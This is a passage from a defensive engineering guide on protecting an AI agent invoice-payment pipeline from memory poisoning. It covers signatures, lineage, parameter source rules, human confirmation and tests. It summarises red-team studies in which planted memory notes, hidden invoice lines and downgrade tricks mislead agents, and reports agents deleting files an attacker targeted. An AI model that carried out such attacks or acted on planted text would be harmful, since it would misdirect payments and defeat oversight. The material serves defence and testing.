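2. It answers them properly but adds a note to its reply. The note describes the target question, gives a false "correction", and limits the correction to questions of that kind, so it doesn't disturb the current answer.
3. The team answers correctly, and the system saves the discussion with the note in it.
4. When the target question comes up, the system presents the note as part of a past success. The malicious agent then urges the others to apply it.

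The researchers ran this on 100 questions from each of three public tests, with GPT-5.4-nano as the model for all agents. The table gives the share of questions that the team normally answered correctly but now answered with the attacker's choice:

| What the attacker did | MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MedMCQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the false claim only during the target question | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
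| Planted the note and then left the team | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Planted the note and urged the others to use it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The same claim persuaded the agents much more when it was presented as a memory of the team's own success than as one agent's opinion. The agents resisted best on MMLU-Pro, probably because they could work out many of those answers themselves. This is a reason to give the checker the purchase order each time, instead of letting it rely on notes about its past approvals.

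A memory system that was more selective about what it stored and retrieved lowered the attack's success rate to between 22.2% and 39.5%. An auditing agent also gave only partial protection. The attacker had some advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as knowing the target question and the order of the questions in advance.

Ahn and Chang didn't test signatures, but signatures would not have stopped this attack. The system itself saved each discussion, so its runtime would have signed the note along with the rest.

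### Recording where a value came from

A signature identifies the writer of a record. *Lineage* lists the earlier records and outside sources that the writer derived the record from. A MemLineage entry stores this list as links, and the signature covers them, so nobody can remove a link without the key.

The paper compares three levels of protection against three kinds of attack. In the first attack, the false entry comes from a writer who isn't in the registry. In the second, the attacker sends it through a route that the agent accepts, such as a tool result or an uploaded document, and the agent signs it. In the third, the agent writes the false entry itself, as a summary of outside text. A score of 1.00 means that the attack succeeded:

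| Defence | Unregistered writer | Accepted through a normal route | Laundered through a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Signatures alone | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Signatures and lineage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These figures come from a deterministic test program, meaning that every run gives the same result. The program contains no language model, and the attacks follow a fixed script. The table therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would prevent an attack in practice.

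The evidence from live models is limited. In the workflow with the vendor's document, adding MemLineage reduced the emails to none in 20 trials with GPT-5.3-Codex and none in 10 with GPT-5.4-mini. With samples this small, the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%. In another live test, all three attacks failed against GPT-5.3-Codex even without a defence. The user's request in that test was unrelated to the planted instruction, so the model was unlikely to follow it.

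### Inheriting the worst trust level

MemLineage gives each entry a trust level from 0 to 3, where a higher number means less trust:

- 0 is for trusted sources, such as the user.
- 1 is for values derived from trusted entries.
- 2 is for values derived from untrusted ones.
- 3 is for outside material, such as web pages and suppliers' documents.

Each link from a source to a new entry has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the source influenced the entry. The new entry inherits the worst level among the sources whose weight is above a chosen threshold.

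Here is a small example with a threshold of 0.3. The numbers in brackets are trust levels, and the numbers on the arrows are weights:

```
purchase order (0) ---0.8---> supplier note
terms document (3) ---0.6---> supplier note
older note     (1) ---0.1---> supplier note

supplier note  (?) ---0.5---> approval
purchase order (0) ---0.9---> approval
```

1. The supplier note has two strong sources, the purchase order at level 0 and the terms document at level 3. The older note has a weight of only 0.1, so it doesn't count.
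2. The worst level among the strong sources is 3, so the supplier note gets level 3.
3. The approval has two strong sources, the supplier note at level 3 and the purchase order at level 0. It also gets level 3.
4. The runtime refuses to let a value at level 2 or 3 justify a payment.

The purchase order influenced the approval more than the note did, but one strong untrusted source is enough to make the approval untrusted, however many trusted sources there are. The paper proves, one link at a time, that the untrusted level always reaches the end of a chain if every link is above the threshold.

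The weights are the main weakness. If the terms document had a weight of 0.2, the rule would ignore it, and both the note and the approval would get level 0. An attacker might cause this by hiding a false claim among a lot of genuine material.

Long chains can have the same effect. In one of the paper's examples, the weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each new summary, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule no longer traces the fifth summary to the outside source. For chains of this length, the paper advises a threshold of at most 0.10.

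The simplest way to set the weights is to give a weight of 1 to everything that was in the model's input, and the results in the table above used this method. It includes everything the runtime recorded, but it also counts documents that had no influence. Another method uses a second model to score each source. This is more selective, but it takes an extra model call for every entry, and text in a source might cause the second model to give that source a low score.

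MemLineage trusts any value that has no strong source, because an instruction typed by the user has no earlier source either. However, this default also makes a value look safe when the link to its source is missing. When the test program wrote an entry derived from an untrusted source and left that source out, the attack succeeded. A stricter setting, which refuses sensitive actions based on entries without sources, stopped the attack but also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the agent acted on a reminder from the user.

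Lineage also depends on an uncompromised runtime, because an attacker who controls the checker's runtime can sign an entry with an empty list of sources. Lineage doesn't show whether a record is current either, which is why MemLineage failed the rollback test.

### Rules on which source may set which value

Lineage alone would stop the invoice pipeline. Every invoice comes from outside the company, so every approval would inherit level 3, and the payment service would never pay an invoice.

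MemLineage therefore adds rules for individual *parameters*, the separate values that a tool needs, such as a recipient and an amount. Each rule names the kinds of source that may set one parameter. Untrusted text can still be in the model's input, but it can't decide where the money goes. For the payment service, the rules might look like this:

| Parameter | Source that may set it | What an invoice can do |
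|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Purchase order | Name the supplier, which has to match |
| Amount | Purchase order, or a person in accounts | Ask for the ordered amount or less |
| Bank account | Supplier list | Nothing |
| Payment date | Supplier list | Nothing |

In run 4867, the hidden line could still mislead the checker's model, but the €18,400 amount would come from a source that isn't allowed to set it.

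The paper compares these rules with a blunter one that refuses every sensitive action if the model's input contains untrusted text. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the blunt rule let the agent complete none of the legitimate actions. The rules for individual parameters blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and let the agent complete 9 of the legitimate actions. Preventing the agent from using its memory at all also stopped the attacks, but it broke all four harmless workflows in another test.

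The runtime also needs to know what to do when a value comes from the wrong source. It can refuse, ask a person, remove the untrusted text and let the model try again, or replace the value with one from a permitted source. The paper tried most of these on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent had instructions to trust what its tools returned. Without a defence, and with signatures alone, all six attacks succeeded. With source rules, none did:

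| Response to a value from the wrong source | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove the text and try again | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Replace the value | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Retrying was wasteful because the model kept producing the same payment request. Replacing the value looks better, but it requires a trusted source. The benchmark supplied the correct bills for this purpose, whereas a real company has to find and label such a source itself. For payments, the system should probably refuse the request and ask a person, because an invoice with the wrong amount may be wrong in other ways.

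### False requirements in a signed list

*Signed but Not Safe*, the study in which a relay rewrote a list of requirements, also gives the clearest measurements of what signing can and can't do when models write the signed content. The full system that Chen and colleagues tested works like this:

1. One agent reads a user's request and lists each requirement. An item consists of an exact quotation from the request and a condition that code can evaluate, such as a limit on the sum of two settings.
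2. Code removes any item whose quotation isn't in the request, then signs the list.
3. Two agents each propose some of the settings, and a third combines them into a decision.
4. Code checks the decision against every condition on the list. If one fails, the third agent gets one more try. If the new decision also fails, the system does nothing.

The researchers compared this with a plain list with no signature or check. They counted *unsafe commits*, decisions that the system carried out even though they violated the original request. The three attacks were the relay that rewrites a requirement, a tool result with a false revision, and a message telling the last agent that a requirement was optional. With Qwen3-8B, the rate of unsafe commits across the three attacks was 69.4% with the plain list and 9.0% with the signed one.

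The signature and the check in code each account for part of this drop. Against the relay, the signature cut the rate from 91.7% to zero. In the other two attacks, nobody altered the list, and the check in code lowered the rates from 64.6% to 14.6% and from 52.1% to 12.5%.

Most of the improvement came from the system refusing to act. Without an attack, the system made the right decision in 43.8% of cases with either the signed list or the plain list. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, rarely made mistakes with the plain list, so they had less to gain. Without an attack, they made unsafe commits slightly more often with the signed list, because the code sometimes enforced a requirement that the first agent had written down wrongly.

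The researchers then attacked the first step. They added one line to the request before the first agent read it. Depending on the version, the line withdrew a requirement, changed it, or told the agent to leave it out. The code then signed whatever list the agent produced:

| Model | Unsafe commits, no attack | Unsafe commits, added line | Unsafe commits, added line and extra gate | Harmless requests the gate refused |
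|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

Every unsafe commit under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. The exact-quotation test didn't help, because the attacker's line was in the text the agent had received.

The gate in the last two columns is a set of extra checks between writing the list and signing it. The most useful one searches the user's text for words such as "must" and "only", and blocks signing if no item on the list covers a sentence containing one of them. It caught all 76 lists that had led to unsafe commits.

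Of the 22 harmless requests that the gate refused with Qwen3-8B (last column), only 4 would have ended in a correct decision without it. Another 7 would have ended in an unsafe commit, and 11 had already failed or stopped without the gate. Across all requests, the gate lowered the share of correct decisions by 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b, and left it unchanged for gemma-4-12b.

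The perfect score in the fourth column probably overstates how well the gate works, because the researchers applied it to recorded runs and took some of its word lists from the attacks themselves. An attacker who quoted the right sentence but changed the number in the condition would get past it. Nobody has tested the gate against attackers who adapt to it.

### Comparing the decision with the original order

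When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list instead of letting it write one, there were no unsafe commits in 240 runs, with or without an attack. The invoice pipeline can get close to this because purchasing staff have already entered its requirements in exact fields in the purchase order, so no model has to extract them.

The payment service can compare the approval with the order before it pays. The signed approval needs one more field for this, the order number:

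```
order = purchase_orders.find(approval.order_number)

if order is nothing:
    ask_person("no order")
if order.supplier != approval.supplier:
    refuse("wrong supplier")
if approval.amount_cents > order.unpaid_cents:
    refuse("more than the order allows")
```

In run 4867, the order allows €1,840, so the service refuses to send €18,400, whatever the checker's model output. The supplier chooses which order number to put on the invoice, but it can use only its own orders and claim no more than the amount still unpaid. If the service reserves that amount as it starts each payment, the check also stops a second invoice for the same goods, which is a common honest mistake.

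A model could also make this comparison, but it would be less accurate than code. Chen and colleagues had a model and code check the same decisions. Of the 61 first decisions that violated a requirement, the code flagged 78.7% and the model 59.0%. The model also raised more false alarms. The code missed violations because of errors in the lists, which a purchase order with exact fields would mostly avoid.

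The checker's model is still useful for questions that code can't easily answer, such as whether "copy paper, 80 g" on the invoice is the "A4 office paper" on the order. The company can let the model reject an invoice that passes the code's comparison, but not approve one that fails. Hidden text can then stop the model from rejecting an invoice, but it can't get an invoice paid if it fails the comparison.

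Comparing an invoice with its order checks only what the order states. It doesn't show whether the boxes arrived undamaged, and it can't be used for invoices that have no order, such as one for an emergency repair. If someone has entered a false order, a false invoice that matches it will pass the check.

### Asking a person to confirm

Payments without an order need another source of authority, usually a person. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in an agent memory that trusts only what the user types and the exact values the user confirms.

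By default, the agent's main model doesn't see untrusted content. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory and returns only a *handle*, a label that stands for the content without revealing it. Before the main model can read the content or use it in a sensitive tool, someone must accept it at a *gate*, where the runtime shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The researchers proved that no outside value can reach a sensitive tool without being accepted at a gate, and checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that the runtime labels sources correctly and shows values faithfully.

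A confirmation covers one exact value for one tool, but not the purpose, the time or the other values in the same call. If an accountant confirms €18,400 for a genuine invoice from Halden Paper, the agent could later pay €18,400 to another confirmed account without the gate requiring a new confirmation. For payments, the person should therefore sign the complete approval, including the run, the supplier, the amount and an expiry.

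Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in memory that takes effect in a later session. Against agents without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the type of memory. When a language model made the decisions at PerMIT's gate, the attack never succeeded. Even when the gate accepted everything, the success rate was between 0% and 10%, so much of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the main model.

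Performance depended on how the gate decided. The four main models scored 86 to 96 out of 100 on a combined measure of seven abilities when the gate always decided correctly. They scored 79 to 90 when each model decided for itself, and as low as 50 when a small model decided.

Scripts and models, not people, made the decisions in these tests, so the results don't show how carefully an accountant would read the fortieth request of the day. Someone who approves everything out of habit offers little protection, and a model that approves requests can be deceived like any other. The company should ask for confirmation only for unusual payments. Code should build the confirmation screen from verified fields, so that persuasive text from the invoice doesn't appear next to the button.

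### Requiring a second approval

The company could also require a second agent to approve each payment. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measure such a rule by the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim accepted. The number is one if a single signature is enough, and two if any two of three signers have to agree. Several signatures from the same signer count as one.

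In a test with the model Llama 4 Maverick, false claims always led to the protected action when the attacker controlled enough signers, and never did when the attacker controlled too few. The code that checked the signatures could not detect that a claim was false. The test demonstrates the mechanism in one model, which the researchers chose partly because it had behaved as expected in a pilot.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the signers' keys are independent and that honest signers don't support false claims. A deceived model breaks the second assumption even if no one has taken control of it. If both checkers run on the same model and read the same remark, one hidden line in that remark may be enough to get both to sign.

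A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a hidden line deceives each checker 5% of the time:

- If the errors are independent, both checkers fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases.
- If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail in about 2.6% of cases.
- If the checkers always make the same errors, both fail in 5% of cases, and the second one adds nothing.

The simulations by Jiang and colleagues also support this. When reviewers tended to make the same errors, more poisoned entries could get through, and reviewers wrongly removed more good ones. Adding reviewers helped only up to a point, after which their quality set the limit. The second checker should therefore use a different model, and preferably different evidence. A checker that sees the purchase order and the delivery note, but not the invoice's remarks, can't be misled by a line hidden in those remarks.

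Requiring more approvals also increases wrongful refusals. If each checker independently rejects 10% of good invoices, requiring both to approve would stop 19% of them. Requiring approval from any two of three would stop only 2.8%, but the chance of deceiving enough checkers would rise from 0.25% to about 0.7%.

A language model that acts on the signatures can also fail to take justified actions. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 took only 0.8% of the justified actions under a two-of-three rule, whereas a payment service in ordinary code would count the signatures. In another experiment, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested the action in more than half of the trials with invalid signatures, but the code refused every request.

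### Which remedies to use

The remedies differ in what they would do about run 4867 and in what they cost:

| Remedy | Effect in run 4867 | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Marks the approval as derived from an outside document | Recording the sources of every entry | Sources that the runtime didn't record |
| Source rules | Refuse an amount that only the invoice supports | A rule for every important parameter | False values in a permitted source |
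| Comparison with the order in code | Refuses €18,400 because the order allows €1,840 | Exact, well-kept order data | False orders, and questions of judgment |
| Confirmation by a person | Gives someone a chance to notice the difference | Staff time and attention | Careless approvals |
| Second approval | Stops the payment if the second checker isn't deceived | A second check, and more wrongful refusals | Errors that both checkers share |

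For the invoice pipeline, the comparison with the order should come first. It takes little compute, doesn't rely on a model's judgement, and catches accidental errors as well as attacks. The source rules for the supplier, the amount and the bank account should go in the same code.

A person should sign for payments without an order and for amounts above a limit such as €10,000. The company could use a second checker for cases that need judgment but are too frequent for staff to handle.

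Lineage is most useful for the supplier notes, because there is no order to compare them with. In a small pipeline, the company can start with the simplest version, in which each note lists every document in the model's input. If any of these came from the supplier, the checker may use the note to help understand an invoice, but not to justify an exception to the order.

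## Testing, introducing and running the checks

One small mistake in `refuse` could make the payer log "bad signature" and then pay anyway, so the company's tests have to look at the money. It sets up a copy of the pipeline with separate keys and a fake bank that records every transfer request. Each test starts with a run that would normally end in a payment, and a tester then changes one thing:

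| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed amount | Edits €1,840 to €18,400 in a signed approval | Refuse: bad signature |
| Missing tag | Removes the signature and leaves the rest | Refuse: wrong format |
| Wrong writer | Stores an approval signed with the invoice reader's key | Refuse: not permitted |
| Copied run | Copies the approval for run 4811 to run 4812 | Refuse: wrong place |
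| Old version | Puts version 7 back after the checker has signed version 8 | Refuse: not current |
| Deleted revocation | Deletes a separate revocation record and leaves the approval | Refuse: not current, because the anchor has a newer version |
| Changed encoding | Adds spaces to the signed JSON without changing a field | Refuse: bad signature |
| Retired key | Stores a new approval signed with `chk-1` | Refuse: unknown key |
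| Unavailable key service | Cuts the checker off from the service before it signs | Wait: the checker stores nothing unsigned |
| Change between check and payment | Replaces the approval after the payment service verifies it but before the service writes `started` | Stop: the transaction fails |

A test passes only if the fake bank received no transfer request. A logged warning is not enough. The tester should also wait at least a minute, because the payer might accept a value on the fourth poll that it refused on the first.

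The company needs an eleventh test, in which nobody tampers with the approval and the service must pay exactly once, because a service that never pays anyone would pass the other ten.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Leong reports that in the first version of the sandbox test, the verifier refused all 300 replayed records, but the logged reason was an invalid tag each time. The records were supposed to test the checks for age and reuse, but those checks never produced a result. In the company's tests, a copied or outdated approval therefore needs a genuine signature, and the tester should compare the logged reason with the table as well as looking at the bank's list.

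Another of Leong's tests repeated the verifier's calculation to determine whether an attack had succeeded, so it could not have reported a failure whatever the verifier did. The fake bank avoids this problem because it shares no code with the payment service.

The company can also check that its tests work by removing the checks they cover. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining the security controls of AI agents, reports that removing particular checks exposed the corresponding faults. In the test copy, a programmer can switch off the comparison of record names and run the copied approval again. The fake bank should then receive a request. If it doesn't, either another check also blocks the copied approval or the test never reached the comparison.

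### Leong's sandbox and attack battery

The current version of Leong's test has 1,350 trials, with 50 for each of three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) in each of nine situations. In five of the situations, the record had a tag from the wrong key, changed content, an expired time, a one-time number that had already been used, or no tag. The verifier rejected all 750 of these records.

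In the other 600 trials, a model could request file deletions in a real folder tree, and the test compared the tree before and after. No file outside the permitted folder disappeared in any of the 1,350 trials. While the runtime held a permission for that folder, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside it, and the runtime refused every attempt.

However, when the attacker's target was inside the permitted folder, the *deputy* (a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its own access) deleted files in 31 of 42 trials, including all 14 with GPT-5.1 and all 14 with Gemini-2.5-Pro. It had a validly signed record asking for a deletion and a valid permission for the folder. The checks worked as designed, but they could not detect that nobody wanted those files deleted. For payments, the comparison with the purchase order has to catch unwanted requests like these.

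Claude Sonnet 5 made only 3 of the 31 deletions, but this is weak evidence of caution because it also completed only 25 of 50 deletions that the owner had approved. The test had limited each reply to 500 tokens, which cut off many of the model's tool requests. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it completed 49 of 50 approved deletions and 8 of 14 malicious ones. Leong found the problem only because the test included approved deletions.

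Leong also ran a battery of 473 attacks, which found one implementation flaw, the future-dated record that passed the age check. Only 33 of the attacks tested the verifier, using altered paths, lookalike tool names, unusual encodings and shifted times. The other 440 never reached it, and the battery recorded them as failed attacks by default. The flaw rate was therefore about 3% of the cases tested, compared with 0.2% if all 473 are counted.

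### What perfect rejection shows

The 750 rejections show only that the code handles five kinds of bad record correctly. The verifier is ordinary code that gives the same result for the same kind of record every time, so repeating a trial added no evidence. Running the trials for three models added nothing either, because every trial ended before a model received the record.

750 rejections without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence only if the trials were random samples of what attackers do. Attackers instead read the source code, try something, study the refusal and try something else, and they need only one case that the programmer overlooked. They could reasonably start with Leong's list of untested cases, which includes stolen keys, parsers that read the same record differently, and changes between the check and the action.

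*CONTINUITY* states the same limit on its results. The results show that the program enforces the rules in its model on every generated case, but they don't give an attack rate or show that the list of faults is complete.

An adaptive test is harder to set up but closer to the real danger. The company can give a tester the source code, the Redis password and full control of the invoice reader in the test copy, then ask the tester to make the fake bank send money. The tester can be a person or a capable AI agent, and should see every refusal and have days to work. Each successful attack becomes a new row in the test table. AWS advises repeating automated tests after every model update, and the company should do the same after every change to the record format, the registry or the payment code.

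### The order of introduction

If the company switched on every check tonight, the payer would refuse every approval already in Redis. A safer order has four stages:

1. *Sign all writes.* Readers first learn to accept both the old format and the new one, since a payer that expects the bare word `approved` would not recognise a signed record. Then every writer starts signing.
2. *Verify and log.* Readers check each record and log failures but act as before. The log reveals forgotten writers, outdated registries and encoding errors.
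3. *Re-sign or retire old records.* The checker reviews open approvals again and signs new ones. The company lets unimportant records expire. Nobody should run a script that signs whatever is in the store, because it would also sign any forgery.
4. *Refuse.* Readers reject anything that fails, and the company removes the setting that lets them merely log it.

Microsoft introduced signatures this way in Kerberos, the protocol that computers in a Windows network use to prove their identity. Kerberos issues tickets, and part of each ticket lists the user's privileges. An attacker could alter that part to gain more. Microsoft's *KB5020805* gives the schedule for adding a new signature to it:

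| Date | What Windows servers did with the new signature |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2022 | Added it to tickets but didn't check it |
| 13 December 2022 | Checked it and logged failures, but still accepted the tickets |
| 11 July 2023 | Refused tickets that failed, unless an administrator switched back to logging |
| 10 October 2023 | Refused them always |

The change took eleven months. Microsoft told administrators to update every server that issues tickets, and then wait for the old tickets to expire, before refusing any. It also postponed one intermediate step by two months. A change to three agents in one company needs the same stages but takes weeks at most.

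Refusing bad signatures was not enough. In April 2024, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw that let a user spoof the signature and bypass these checks, according to *How to manage PAC Validation changes related to CVE-2024-26248 and CVE-2024-29056*.

### The downgrade attack

None of this protects any money until stage 4. During stage 2, an attacker with the Redis password can still write the bare word `approved`, and the payer will log a missing signature and send €18,400. In the log, the forgery looks just like a record from a writer that someone forgot to update.

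Refusing wrong signatures but accepting missing ones, because the old records have none, allows a *downgrade attack*, in which the attacker makes a reader fall back on older, weaker rules. Suppose an attacker changes the amount in a signed approval. The signature no longer matches, so the attacker removes it and stores the rest in the old format, and the payer accepts the record. This compromise still stops accidents and careless attackers, but it might be worse than plain logging if it persuades the company that the work is done.

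The payment service has to decide from its own settings whether a record needs a signature, because an attacker could also edit any field in the record that controlled this. On the day signatures become required, the service lists the unpaid runs that still have old approvals, and a person confirms each one against the invoice and the order. Every other run needs a valid signature from that day on, whatever its record contains.

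The company can shorten the dangerous period by moving records to the signed format one kind at a time, starting with approvals. A forgotten copy of the old payer on another server would still accept unsigned values, so the company should give the new payment service a new bank login and cancel the old one.

### The cost of false alarms

A verifier that rejects genuine records can do a lot of damage even when there is no attacker. Suppose the company grows to 2 million signed reads a day and each one leads to an action. If 0.01% of those reads fail verification because the writer and the reader encode the record differently, the pipeline stops 2,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200 legitimate actions a day.

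If the checks raise about 200 alerts a day and a person needs five minutes for each, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours of work a day. A real forgery once a month would be one alert among about 6,000, and staff who have seen thousands of harmless ones will probably dismiss it. At that point somebody usually suggests accepting records with bad signatures "for now", which lets forged records through again.

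Encoding errors usually cluster around particular inputs. For example, every invoice from a supplier with an "é" in its name might fail the check, and fail again on each retry. The remedy is to fix the encoder rather than loosen the check.

The logging stage is the time to find these errors. To average no more than one false alarm a day, the company needs an error rate of at most 1 in 2 million. By a common statistical rule, it can be 95% confident of this after about 6 million reads without a failure, or three days of traffic. That assumes the three days are typical, so it makes sense to include a month-end and at least one invoice from every regular supplier.

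### What the checks cost in time

*MemLineage* has the most detailed timings of a complete system. Its tests ran on a single processor core, without naming the processor, and these are the medians in microseconds (millionths of a second):

| Operation | Time (µs) |
|---|---|
| Encode an entry | 8.0 |
| Make an Ed25519 signature | 27.5 |
| Check an Ed25519 signature | 80.8 |
| Add an entry to the Merkle log | 3.7 |
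| Check a proof from a log of 64 entries | 3.2 |
| Work out the trust level from 8 sources | 1.0 |
| Apply the policy for a tool call | 0.7 |
| Write a complete entry | 213.6 |
| Verify a complete entry | 81.9 |
| Verify and label 8 retrieved entries | 717.8 |

Checking the signature takes nearly all of the time needed to verify an entry, while signing takes only about an eighth of the time needed to write one.

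Published measurements of HMAC in agent systems are scarce. MemLineage proposes a faster design with HMAC but doesn't measure it. *Ember* (2026), which describes an encrypted messaging app, reports an average HMAC time of 1.4 milliseconds for 1 KB of data. That would make HMAC about 50 times slower than Ed25519 signing, which can't be right on the same machine because Ed25519 signing already hashes the record twice. The figure probably reflects the app and the devices it ran on. The company should time HMAC on its own server and expect a few microseconds.

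Signature times vary less. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a design for signing AI software packages, reports that signing with Ed25519 took 33 microseconds and checking a signature took 41. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) used ECDSA, another common signature scheme, and reports about 100 microseconds for each step.

A call to a remote key service takes far longer. For its *AWS XKS Performance Summary*, the security company Thales timed its own key manager, which lets AWS customers keep their keys outside AWS. Ten simulated users completed 548 operations a second, so each operation took about 18 milliseconds on average, of which only about 1 millisecond was network delay. The test didn't measure HMAC calls, and a vendor's test of its own product may be flattering, but the result is useful as an order of magnitude.

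| Operation | Time | Source | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC over 1 KB | 1,400 µs | *Ember* | User devices |
| Ed25519, sign and check | 27.5 and 80.8 µs | *MemLineage* | One core, unnamed |
| Ed25519, sign and check | 33 and 41 µs | *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* | Unnamed, with Erlang's crypto library |
| ECDSA, sign and check | 102 and 89 µs | *Authenticated Workflows* | 8 cores, 16 GB of memory |
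| Remote key operation | 18,000 µs | Thales | 8 processors, 64 GB of memory |

For 2 million reads a day, checking Ed25519 signatures locally at MemLineage's speed takes 2.7 minutes of processor time. Sending each check to a service as fast as Thales' would add a total of about ten hours of waiting across all readers. With public-key signatures, the payment service can check locally and leave only signing to the key service. MACs don't allow local checking if the key must stay inside the key service.

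Cloud services also limit the rate of requests. AWS's *Request quotas* lists default limits of 10,000 and 20,000 requests a second, and making and checking MACs counts towards the same limit as encryption and decryption. Two million reads a day average only 23 a second, so the limit matters mainly if another program in the company uses it up.

Checks that do more than verify one signature take longer, but still little time. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes encrypted, signed receipts for agents' actions, which take about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to check. A proof in *CONTINUITY* takes 4.2 milliseconds to verify. Asking a language model to judge a prompt takes 150 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Authenticated Workflows*. If checks make a pipeline too slow, dropping a model-based check would therefore save far more time than dropping a signature.

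### What to monitor

Once the checks are running, the company should watch:

- refused records, counted by reason, writer and kind of record;
- the number of checks the payment service makes, since payments without checks mean that something bypasses the verifier;
- transfers on the bank statement without a matching approval in the checker's own log, which may reveal a stolen key;
- signatures made by the key service without a matching record, for the same reason;
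- every change to the writer registry, the table of permissions and the settings of the payment service;
- the age of the oldest payment on hold, and failures of the anchor and the key service;
- differences between the clocks of the checker and the payment service.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* also recommends alarms for an agent that suddenly starts writing very often or tries to read memory belonging to another part of the system. Either behavior could be the first sign that the agent has been taken over, before any signature check fails.

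Somebody also has to receive the alarms. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* describes a common fault in which monitoring captures events but sends no alerts, so the company discovers an attack only when it investigates afterwards. Somebody should also look regularly at the records set aside after a refusal. AWS recommends reviewing quarantined inputs to find new attack patterns.

### After a suspected forgery or a lost key

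If the bank statement shows €18,400 paid to Halden Paper but the checker's log has no approval for that run, someone else may have the checker's key.

1. *Stop actions.* The company switches off the payment service, asks the bank to recall the transfer, and copies Redis, the registry and all logs before anyone changes them.
2. *Revoke.* An administrator revokes every key that the attacker could have used and confirms that each reader has loaded the new registry. The replacement keys have to come from a machine that the attacker never controlled.
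3. *Find dependent records.* A forged note or approval may have influenced others, so the search can't end with the first bad record.
4. *Restore.* The checker reviews the affected invoices again from the original PDFs and purchase orders, and signs new versions. The company uses a backup only where it matches the anchor.

Lineage makes step 3 much easier, because a program can search for entries that name the forged one as a source, then for entries that name those, and so on until it finds no more. A false supplier note from March might lead to eleven approvals and then eleven payments. If the runtime didn't record sources, or the attacker controlled it, the company has to suspect everything the checker wrote since the earliest possible break-in.

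Investigators will need the bad records later, so nobody should simply delete them. MemLineage writes a *tombstone* instead, a log entry that names the removed record and the reason, and keeps the original log entry. AWS's memory service for agents similarly marks outdated records as invalid and leaves them in its history.

The company should add the forged record to its tests before turning the payment service back on. It should also practise all of this in the test copy at least once a year. The most useful measurement from such a drill is the time between revoking a key and the last reader refusing it, because an attacker with a stolen key can keep using it until then.

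### A reviewer's list

AWS's scale for secure agent memory puts a cryptographic check on every read at level four of five, and routine attack exercises at level five. A company could claim either level on paper, so a reviewer should ask to see evidence:

1. The inventory matches the record names that are in the store today.
2. All eleven tests passed on the version now in use, according to the fake bank's list.
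3. Switching off any single check made at least one test fail.
4. No setting lets the payment service accept an unsigned record.
5. Ten recent transfers, chosen by the reviewer, each lead back to a signed approval, a version in the anchor and a purchase order or a person's signature.
6. A tester with full control of the invoice reader spent several days trying to get a false payment through, and the company fixed whatever worked.
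7. The company knows last month's number of false alarms, and who dealt with them.
8. In the last drill, staff revoked a key, found the dependent records and restored the pipeline, and they wrote down how long it took.
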